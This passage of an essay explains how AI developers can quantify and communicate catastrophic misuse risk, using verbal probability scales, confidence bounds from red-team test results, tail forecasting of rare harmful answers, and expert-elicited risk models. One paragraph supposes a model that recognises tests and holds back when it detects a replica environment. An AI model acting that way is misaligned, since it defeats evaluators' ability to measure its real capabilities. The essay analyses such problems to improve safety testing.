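|---|---|---|---|
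| Virtually certain, almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Not used | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not, roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | Not used | 1–5% |
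| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (ICD 203), almost impossible (EFSA) | 0–1% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist or a food safety expert. The IPCC's categories also overlap, so an event with a 2% chance can correctly be called "unlikely", "very unlikely" or "extremely unlikely". A developer that grades its claims with phrases like these, as Anthropic did in August 2026, would help its readers a lot by publishing the probability range each phrase stands for, and it could use an existing scale.

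But these scales are too coarse for the most important claims about AI. The IPCC and EFSA put everything below 1% in a single category, and the ICD 203 scale stops at 1%. The fictional developer would have to use the same phrase for a yearly blackout risk of 1 in 200 as for one of 1 in 10 million. Verbal scales suit questions like "Has this model crossed our threshold?", where the probability may well be 20% or 60%. For rare disasters, the developer needs numbers or a new scale with several steps below 1%.

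When authors have enough information, the IPCC prefers that they give a probability range, such as 90–95%, rather than describe the likelihood in words. It also forbids them to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. EFSA's scale has a separate entry for experts who can't give any probability, and EFSA tells them to report the question as inconclusive.

### Rating the evidence separately

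A probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has been tossed 10,000 times and to one that has never been tossed. The IPCC guidance therefore has authors rate their evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between its sources as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to judge their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The guidance warns against reading this confidence as a probability.

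ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, and it bans analysts from putting both in one sentence because the result can be ambiguous. For example, a hurried reader could take "We have low confidence that the risk is low" as either a warning or a reassurance.

Neither system has worked perfectly. Researchers at the National Intelligence University found that agencies struggled to apply an earlier version of ICD 203 and used its confidence levels inconsistently because it didn't define them. The 2015 version lists what confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but still doesn't define the difference between "high" and "moderate". Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticizes the IPCC for making readers keep track of separate scales for likelihood, evidence, agreement and confidence.

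A developer can get most of the benefit by adding one rating to an estimate. Wilson and colleagues recommend rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. They report some consensus among risk researchers that a probability with this label is more informative and trustworthy than one with other kinds of uncertainty judgement. They also stress that "weak" isn't a criticism of the assessors. A careful team with little data has weak knowledge, but its assessment may still be better than one from a team that has plenty of data and hides its assumptions.

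### How readers take words and ranges

In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from a 2007 IPCC report conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the IPCC's official meanings, even among people who could consult the official scale.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Some people read the IPCC's probability terms alone, and others read them with the percentage range beside them. Across the samples, people interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range in the sentence moved their interpretations towards the official meanings and made the terms easier to tell apart.

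Because of this pull towards the middle, a developer who avoids numbers may frighten the public more than one who gives them. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 25% takes away a far more alarming claim than the developer meant. However, the studies tested phrases for fairly ordinary probabilities, so they can't show how people would read "very low" when it means 1 in 100,000. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers may interpret such words differently depending on how bad the outcome would be.

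Some communicators worry that giving a range looks like admitting ignorance and makes people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, immigration and the number of tigers in the world. Some saw a single figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. One experiment ran in a live article on the BBC News website.

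Participants in the experiments noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is good evidence that ranges don't destroy trust. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because the experiments used present facts from sources with no obvious stake in them. Readers might respond quite differently to a company that gives a range for how dangerous its own product is.

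### Objections to publishing numbers

Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies both expertise and evidence. Most people who hear "10%" from the head of a research team will assume it is an expert's measurement. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold accepts that probabilities can help people compare their beliefs in private, but wants researchers to warn the public without giving a number.

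He is right about how people hear such figures, but his objection is much stronger against a ten-year extinction estimate than against a claim about one model in one year. The fictional developer has 1,000 test results, knows its safeguards, and can count past attacks on power networks. "The risk is low" from the same expert also implies expertise and evidence, and its vagueness makes it harder to find out if there was little of either.

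The IPCC's rules support part of Gold's case. They allow authors to give a probability for an event only if their confidence in it is at least "high". A developer that followed this strictly might never publish a probability of catastrophe. But the same guidance encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes with very large effects, with figures where possible. A range labelled "weak evidence" seems a reasonable compromise, provided the range is wide. It is harder to say whether a safety argument can have a meaningful probability of being correct.

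The Cipher Brief, a security news site, overstates a related complaint about false precision when it says that ICD 203 expects analysts to judge probabilities to within five percentage points, which no human can do. Only the two outermost categories are that narrow, and "unlikely" spans 25 points. The article's author, who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments, also says that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. This is more worrying, because it suggests that a printed scale changes little unless someone enforces it. He writes that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the standards and adds in brackets that this means less than 30% of the time, evidently because he felt that the words needed a number.

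A number is also easy to misquote. The headline *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) changed Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" to "10%". The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributed the figure to the wrong person and shortened the period from ten years to about four. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the headline combined his date with Hubinger's percentage. The article itself kept the two claims separate.

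Because Hubinger's post stated the full claim, anyone could compare it with the headlines and see these mistakes, which would be impossible with "the risk is low". A developer can make such mistakes less likely by putting the event, the period and the figure in one short sentence that journalists can quote instead of writing their own. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest also giving the chance of the good outcome, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

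Even an accurate quotation can mislead. Axios observes that people inside an AI lab can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety predicting a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. A researcher who means "somewhere between 1% and 40%, and I don't know where" would be clearer saying that.

Lawyers have their own reasons to prefer vague risk claims. In November 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that four nonprofits had asked a California court to stop five companies from developing new models, partly because the companies themselves had acknowledged the danger. Anthropic had a further concern because it was about to sell shares to the public. The State of AI noted that the company would soon have to describe its risks in a filing that its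 officers and directors sign.

But words can be used in a lawsuit as easily as figures can. Swenson's examples of executives who have acknowledged the danger include both Amodei's 1 in 4 and Elon Musk's phrase "civilization destruction", which contains no number. To avoid giving opponents anything to use in court, a company would have to stop discussing catastrophic risk altogether, which California's law and the European code don't allow. Fear of being wrong is also a poor reason to be vague. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the chance of error, and a safety team could adopt the same rule.

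### Rewriting "the risk is low"

The fictional developer starts with "The risk that our model will cause a major blackout is low." It can begin by fixing what the sentence is about and leave "low" alone for now:

> There is a low risk that, in the 12 months after release, someone will use this model, with the safeguards listed below, to cause a power cut affecting at least ____ people for at least ____ hours. We will count an attack if our logs or an official investigation show that the attacker used the model to plan or carry it out.

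The wording now includes a test for what counts as "use", so people who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on whether the event has happened. It covers the total risk, including attacks that would have succeeded without the model.

Next, the developer replaces "low" with figures:

> We are ____% sure that the rate of such attacks is below one every ____ years. We estimate the probability of at least one in these 12 months at 1 in ____. If we count only attacks that would have failed without our model, we estimate that probability at 1 in ____.

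The upper bound and the probability are separate figures because the probability of harm can be higher than the bound, as with the analyst who was 90% sure that her safeguards worked. Readers can't directly check the last figure, the added risk, but they can see how much of the developer's reassurance depends on the argument that attackers have other tools.

The third step is to say who believes this, on what evidence, and what would change their minds:

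> This is the median estimate of ____ members of our safety team, whose estimates ranged from 1 in ____ to 1 in ____. It is based on 1,000 failed attempts by our own testers on a replica network. We consider this evidence weak because no outside team has repeated the test. We will withdraw the estimate if anyone completes the attack in testing or if we loosen the safeguards. An outside team will make another 1,000 attempts by ____, and we are ____% sure it will succeed no more than ____ times.

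The developer added the last sentence because a year without a blackout would be little evidence about whether the bound was right. The outside team will report its result within months, and if that result exceeds the stated limit, the developer will have to explain why.

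## Setting an upper bound from test results

Most of the figures missing from the fictional developer's draft depend on the model's success rate per attempt. The 1,000 failed attempts put an upper bound on that rate, which takes one line to calculate, but few testers calculate it. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without an interval around them.

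### When every attempt fails

Call an attempt "clean" if the model doesn't complete the attack, and let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds. (Reliability engineers use the opposite word. For them the harmful event is a "failure" of the software.) If the attempts are independent and $p$ is the same each time, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at coverage level $C$ is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have a chance of only $1-C$:

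$$(1-p)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1-(1-C)^{1/n}$$

With 1,000 attempts and 95% coverage, this gives $1-0.05^{1/1000} = 0.00299$, which is the developer's bound of about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%.

The "rule of three" approximates the 95% bound as $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. Going from 95% to 99% confidence therefore takes about 50% more attempts for the same bound, while cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many. The exact formula also explains why 59 clean runs satisfy the "95/95" rule in nuclear safety, which requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases are acceptable.

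### When some attempts succeed

If the model had completed the attack twice in 1,000 attempts, the developer would look for the rate at which two or fewer successes would have only a 5% chance. For $k$ successes, the bound is the $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=1-C$$

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound (1934). A spreadsheet can calculate it as the $C$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. When $k=0$, it reduces to the formula for a clean run. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to limit how often a language model gives wrong answers. Statisticians call the bound "exact" because its coverage never falls below the stated level, though it can be higher.

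| Successes in 1,000 attempts | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

A developer that sees two successes will usually fix the weakness and test again. It can't then drop the two successes and keep the 998 clean attempts, because those were on a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that a long clean run afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. So the count should go back to zero whenever the developer retrains the model or changes its safeguards.

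### Repeated tries at the same task

Suppose the testers built 50 tasks and had the model try each one 20 times, instead of inventing 1,000 different attacks. If the model lacks a skill that a task requires, it will probably fail all 20 times, so the last 19 tries add little information to the first.

Statisticians describe this with a within-task correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if a repeat try is as informative as a new task, and 1 if all tries at a task always end the same way. With $m$ tries per task, the test is worth roughly this many independent attempts:

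$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is $1000/(1+19\times 0.5)$, or about 95, which raises the 95% upper bound from 0.3% to about 3%. A correlation of 0.1 would raise it to 0.9%.

A correlation of 0.5 isn't especially pessimistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 always solved about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each of the mixed tasks half the time, the correlation would be about two thirds.

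The effective sample size is an approximation, because different patterns of success can produce the same correlation. If the model could solve 6% of the tasks half the time and the others never, an exact calculation would give a bound of 2.9%. If its success rates varied smoothly from task to task, following a beta distribution, the bound would be 1.7%. If the model fails every attempt, the developer also can't measure the correlation from that test and has to estimate it from easier tasks that the model sometimes solves, or from an earlier model.

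Repeating a task soon stops adding much information. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, even a million of them give only as much information as two independent attempts, so the developer should spend its testing budget on new tasks.

### From one attempt to a year of use

The developer expects 10,000 serious attempts to black out a power network during the year. If each has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

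$$1-(1-p)^N$$

At the 0.3% bound, the developer should expect about 30 successful attacks, and at least one would be almost certain.

To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the success rate would have to be at most about 1 in a million. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3 million attempts without a success to be 95% sure of that. In general, the developer needs about $3N/q$ such attempts, where $q$ is the largest acceptable chance of a success in the year.

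Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. They consider an observer who begins with no idea of a program's failure rate, which they model by treating all rates as equally plausible. After the program has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the observer's probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

So a clean run of any length gives only even odds of another equally long one. If we count attempts instead of hours, the developer's 1,000 clean attempts give a probability of 1,000/11,000, or 9%, of getting through 10,000 real ones without a successful attack. The developer would need about 990,000 clean attempts to bring the probability of a successful attack in those 10,000 down to 1%. That is fewer than 3 million because the goal is weaker. The developer assigns a 1% probability to a successful attack, but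 it isn't 95% sure that the underlying rate is low enough.

The developer can use the same reasoning to predict how many times the outside team will succeed in another 1,000 attempts. If the outsiders are no more skilled than the developer's own testers and all the attempts are independent, the developer can be 50% sure that the team will have no successes and 97% sure that it will have no more than four.

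The figure of 10,000 attempts is also an estimate, and an error in it matters as much as an error in the success rate. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 95% of those involving hate speech. Because hate speech requests were also almost three times as common, their estimated exposure was about 7 in 100,000 queries, compared with 1 in 100,000 for self-harm. Past use is a less reliable guide to the number of attempted cyberattacks, since one attacker who finds a working method may publish it for thousands of others.

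### Errors that more attempts won't fix

The bounds still assume that the testers got as much out of the model as attackers will. Getting less is called under-elicitation. METR tries to avoid it by practising on a small set of tasks first. It chooses software that gives the model tools and manages its work, fixes failures unrelated to ability, and later checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. An attacker with better tools and six months to work may still get more out of the model.

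If attackers succeed five times as often as the testers, a 3% bound should be 15%. More attempts with the testers' tools would lower the 3% but wouldn't measure the factor of five. To estimate that factor, the developer could take easier tasks that the model sometimes solves, give them to a stronger team with a bigger budget, and compare that team's success rate with the testers'.

A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem. If it holds back whenever the network looks like a replica, the 1,000 clean attempts show only how it behaves when it detects a test. A million more attempts on the same replica would make the bound very low without correcting this error. More realistic replicas would help, as would checking logs of real use for behaviour that never appeared in tests.

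The tasks may also be easier or harder than real attacks. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be far more reliable at one site than at another. When they wrote, nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work, so tests like these may overstate how well a model would do in a real attack. A test may also understate it. For example, a real power company may have an old password that nobody changed, which a replica would lack. A developer should at least say which way it expects its own test to err.

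### When the tasks are too easy

The developer's test was hard enough that the model failed every time, but tests of the most capable models are increasingly too easy. If a model solved all 38 tasks in a test, its testers could be 95% sure that it would solve at least 92% of similar tasks, but they would have no upper limit on what it could do with harder ones. METR had this problem with Claude Mythos 5, even though the model did fail some tasks.

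METR's time-horizon estimates show how an interval behaves as a test approaches this point. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. METR runs the model on its tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. It calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation on many random samples drawn from the results.

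METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Between the two models, the ratio of the estimate to the lower limit fell from 2.7 to 2.3, while the ratio of the upper limit to the estimate rose from 4.2 to 5.5. METR had few very long tasks, so its data became least informative about the upper limit, which matters most for safety. In May 2026, METR began to label all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

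These intervals reflect which tasks and results happened to be sampled, but they don't cover mistakes in the analysis, which also have more effect near saturation. METR (2026) disclosed in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. The method also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

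The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%, but that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, such an error could raise the upper end of the interval from 66 hours to about 150. The pace of improvement was much more certain than the horizons, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A developer may therefore have good evidence of how fast its models are improving but poor evidence of what the latest one can do.

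METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Harder tasks can restore an upper bound for a while, but METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

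### Forecasting rare successes from near misses

Counting successes treats all failed attempts alike, even though some may have come much closer to succeeding than others. A model might refuse a forbidden question when asked once but answer it once in every 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls that 1 in 10,000 the question's elicitation probability. The paper's method, a form of tail extrapolation, uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of questions.

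They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one question in $n$ exceeds. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for large $n$, $Q(n)$ lies close to a straight line when plotted against $\log n$:

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q(n)+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line.

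Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of questions grew tenfold. The method assumes that it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 questions would then get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although the worst of the 1,000 tested questions gets one only once in 10,000 tries.

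To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and put them to Claude models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the value for the worst question in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, and 86% were when forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000.

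The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the worst ones.

A forecast that is too low a third of the time isn't an upper bound. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work, but a developer could produce a rough bound by testing the method on its own data. It would make many forecasts from small samples of its questions, record how far each fell below the true value, and multiply its final forecast by the factor that would have brought 95% of the test forecasts up to or above the true value.

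Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and they drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate tiny probabilities directly, from the probabilities a model assigns to each word of a harmful answer. The fictional developer can't do this for a cyberattack with hundreds of steps, and if all 20 tries at every task fail, it has only zeros and no trend to extrapolate. It could use the method for one step of the attack, such as whether the model agrees to help at all.

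### How far testing alone can go

Aircraft engineers need failure rates far below any in the developer's test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test flight software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Standards this strict are reasonable for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one failure in a billion hours, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure.

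Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Each bug takes longer to find than the one before, because the bugs that cause failures most often show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

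Butler and Finelli describe one exception that matters for AI. Testers can verify a very low failure rate if the system rarely receives inputs in real use and each test runs quickly. A program that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 16 days of testing. An AI developer is in a similar position because it can run many copies of its model at once. If one attack attempt takes an hour, 10,000 copies can make 3 million attempts in under two weeks.

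But the attempts have to be different, and for AI, realistic variety is scarcer than testing time. At a within-task correlation of 0.5, each task counts as at most two independent attempts, however often it is repeated, so 3 million independent attempts would take at least 1.5 million tasks. An AI system could write that many, but tasks from one generator would probably resemble each other, and correlation between tasks would then become the problem.

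Some regulators respond by limiting the reliability anyone may claim. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate protection.

### Adding what the developer knew before the test

A Bayesian analysis can combine the test with other evidence, such as a good argument that the model lacks a skill the attack requires. But this prior belief can supply nearly all of the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one example that meets this condition, the observer already put the chance at 45.8% before the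 test, so the test raised it by only 4.2 percentage points.

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the part of her belief that she can defend, for example "I am 90% sure that the success rate is at most 1 in a million". Many priors fit that statement, and she reports the worst answer that any of them gives after the test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the chance that software will get through a number of future uses without failing.

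In the developer's case, let $\theta=0.9$ be the belief that the rate is at most $y=10^{-6}$, and let $k$ be the number of clean test attempts and $N=10{,}000$ the number of real ones. The worst-case chance of a year without a successful attack is the smallest value of

$$\frac{\theta(1-y)^{k+N}+(1-\theta)(1-x)^{k+N}}{\theta(1-y)^{k}+(1-\theta)(1-x)^{k}}$$

over all rates $x$ above $y$. After 1,000 clean attempts, the most damaging value of $x$ is about 1 in 4,000. A model with that success rate would have a 78% chance of passing the test and a 92% chance of at least one successful attack in the year. Much higher rates would probably have shown up in the test, and much lower ones would do less harm.

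| Clean test attempts | Worst-case chance of at least one successful attack in the year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.4% |

An assessor who treated all rates as equally plausible would put the chance at 91% after 1,000 clean attempts, so a defensible prior matters far more than the test itself. With this prior, 100,000 clean attempts bring the chance close to 1%, whereas that assessor would need 990,000. But the estimate then depends on whether the developer can justify the 90%, and the remaining 10% has to cover the chance that the developer's argument is wrong.

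A company's past record is seldom enough to justify such a prior. If a development method has worked all $n$ times it was used, Littlewood and Strigini give $(n+1)/(n+2)$ as the probability that it will work next time, for someone who began with no opinion. After five models released without a disaster, the probability that the sixth also avoids one would be 86%. Even that figure assumes the new model is like the old ones, but developers build new models to do things the old ones couldn't.

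Salako and Muhammad stress that the method is conservative only for the claim it was calculated for. The prior that is most pessimistic about the next 10,000 attempts may not be the most pessimistic about an upper bound on the rate, so an assessor who changes the claim has to repeat the calculation. The formula above also assumes that attempts are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results significantly.

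*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence can start to fall as clean runs accumulate. If the true rate is 1 in a million, 10 million independent attempts should produce about ten successes. Seeing none is easier to explain if the attempts were near copies of each other, in which case they are weak evidence about the rate. The developer should therefore estimate how correlated its attempts are before it runs the test, using easier tasks or an earlier model, and include that estimate in the calculation.

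## Building a range from risk models and expert judgement

The fictional developer's 1,000 failed attempts put an upper limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds. But no test can measure how many people will attack a power network next year, or how much damage a blackout would do. To estimate the risk, the developer therefore needs a risk model, which means splitting the harm into factors, putting a range on each factor and combining the ranges.

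SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, made one of the first systematic attempts to build ranges from risk models and expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

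### From a scenario to a distribution of losses

The team first chose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The methodology's example lists allow 560 combinations. The team kept nine, mostly common and realistic attacks in which it expected AI to help. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two of them, sabotage of a small infrastructure facility and sabotage of a large one, resemble the developer's blackout.

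Next, the team split each scenario into four factors:

$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{loss per success}$$

An attack with several steps, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it, succeeds only if every step does. Its probability of success is therefore the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous steps worked. Small changes in these probabilities can greatly change the result. Ten steps at 80% each give an 11% chance of success, while ten steps at 90% give 35%.

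In the third step, the team used incident data and case studies to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews caught mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

The team then linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each task, it asked experts to suppose that the task was the hardest a model could reliably solve, and to estimate the factor for attackers who had that model. The answers form a curve relating benchmark score to risk. When a better model comes out, anyone can use the curve to get a new estimate without consulting the experts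 again, but the upper part of the curve covers abilities that no expert had yet seen in use.

The fifth step, questioning the experts, took the most work. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part, and they covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges, covering five tasks for each of ten factors, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts, made by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional backgrounds. So no human panel estimated how much AI helps in the two infrastructure scenarios, though one expert checked the simulated figures for implausible values.

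Finally, the team combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats these steps many times. The 95% upper bound is the loss that only 5% of the results exceed.

### What the studies found

The AI systems available in October 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues present the ranges mainly as charts, with bars covering the middle half of each distribution. The bars help readers compare scenarios but don't give a developer an upper bound at 90% or 95%.

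In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance of success at a single step of an attack, in which criminals who have tricked their way into a large company try to create and deploy malware. They told the experts to assume a 25% chance without AI. The experts estimated 30–35% with the language models of early 2025, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks.

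In the cyber study, the simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of how much AI raised the total loss could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers don't yet recommend using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results are more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

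In two scenarios, the estimated loss fell when attackers had AI. The authors attribute this partly to simulated experts who thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to ranges that were too narrow. Narrowing a range can lower the expected loss even if the median stays the same. Suppose the loss per attack follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of $1 million and a 95th percentile of $10 million. The expected loss is then $2.7 million, because a few very large losses pull it above the median. If an overconfident expert cuts the 95th percentile to $3 million, the expected loss falls to $1.25 million.

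### When factors move together

The fictional developer's specialists have a median estimate of about 10,000 serious attempts next year, and are 95% sure there will be fewer than 50,000. Their median estimate of the success rate is 1 in a million, and they are 95% sure it's below 1 in 100,000. These success rates come from the specialists' judgement of what the attack requires, because the test alone can't support figures that low. Multiplying the medians gives 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century.

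It is tempting to multiply the upper bounds as well, which gives 0.5 a year, or one every two years. This is the right 95% bound only if the two factors always move together. If they are independent, both are unlikely to be very high at once, and the bound is about 0.17, or one every six years. In general, suppose two lognormal factors have 95th percentiles $a$ and $b$ times their medians, and the correlation between their logarithms is $\rho$. The 95th percentile of their product is then $k$ times its median, where

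$$k=\exp\sqrt{(\ln a)^2+(\ln b)^2+2\rho\,\ln a\,\ln b}$$

With $a=5$ and $b=10$, $k$ is about 17 when the factors are independent and 50 when they move together.

| Correlation | 95% upper bound, attacks per year | Average, attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The median is 0.01 in every row, so readers who see only a developer's median and its two input ranges cannot tell which row applies. The developer also has to state the dependence it assumed between the two inputs.

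The number of attackers and their chance of success probably do move together, since a published attack method would raise both. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this link but left it out of their model to keep the calculation manageable. Their simulation does capture some dependence, because each run uses one expert's estimates for all the factors. It therefore never combines a pessimist's estimate of the number of attackers with an optimist's estimate of their success rate.

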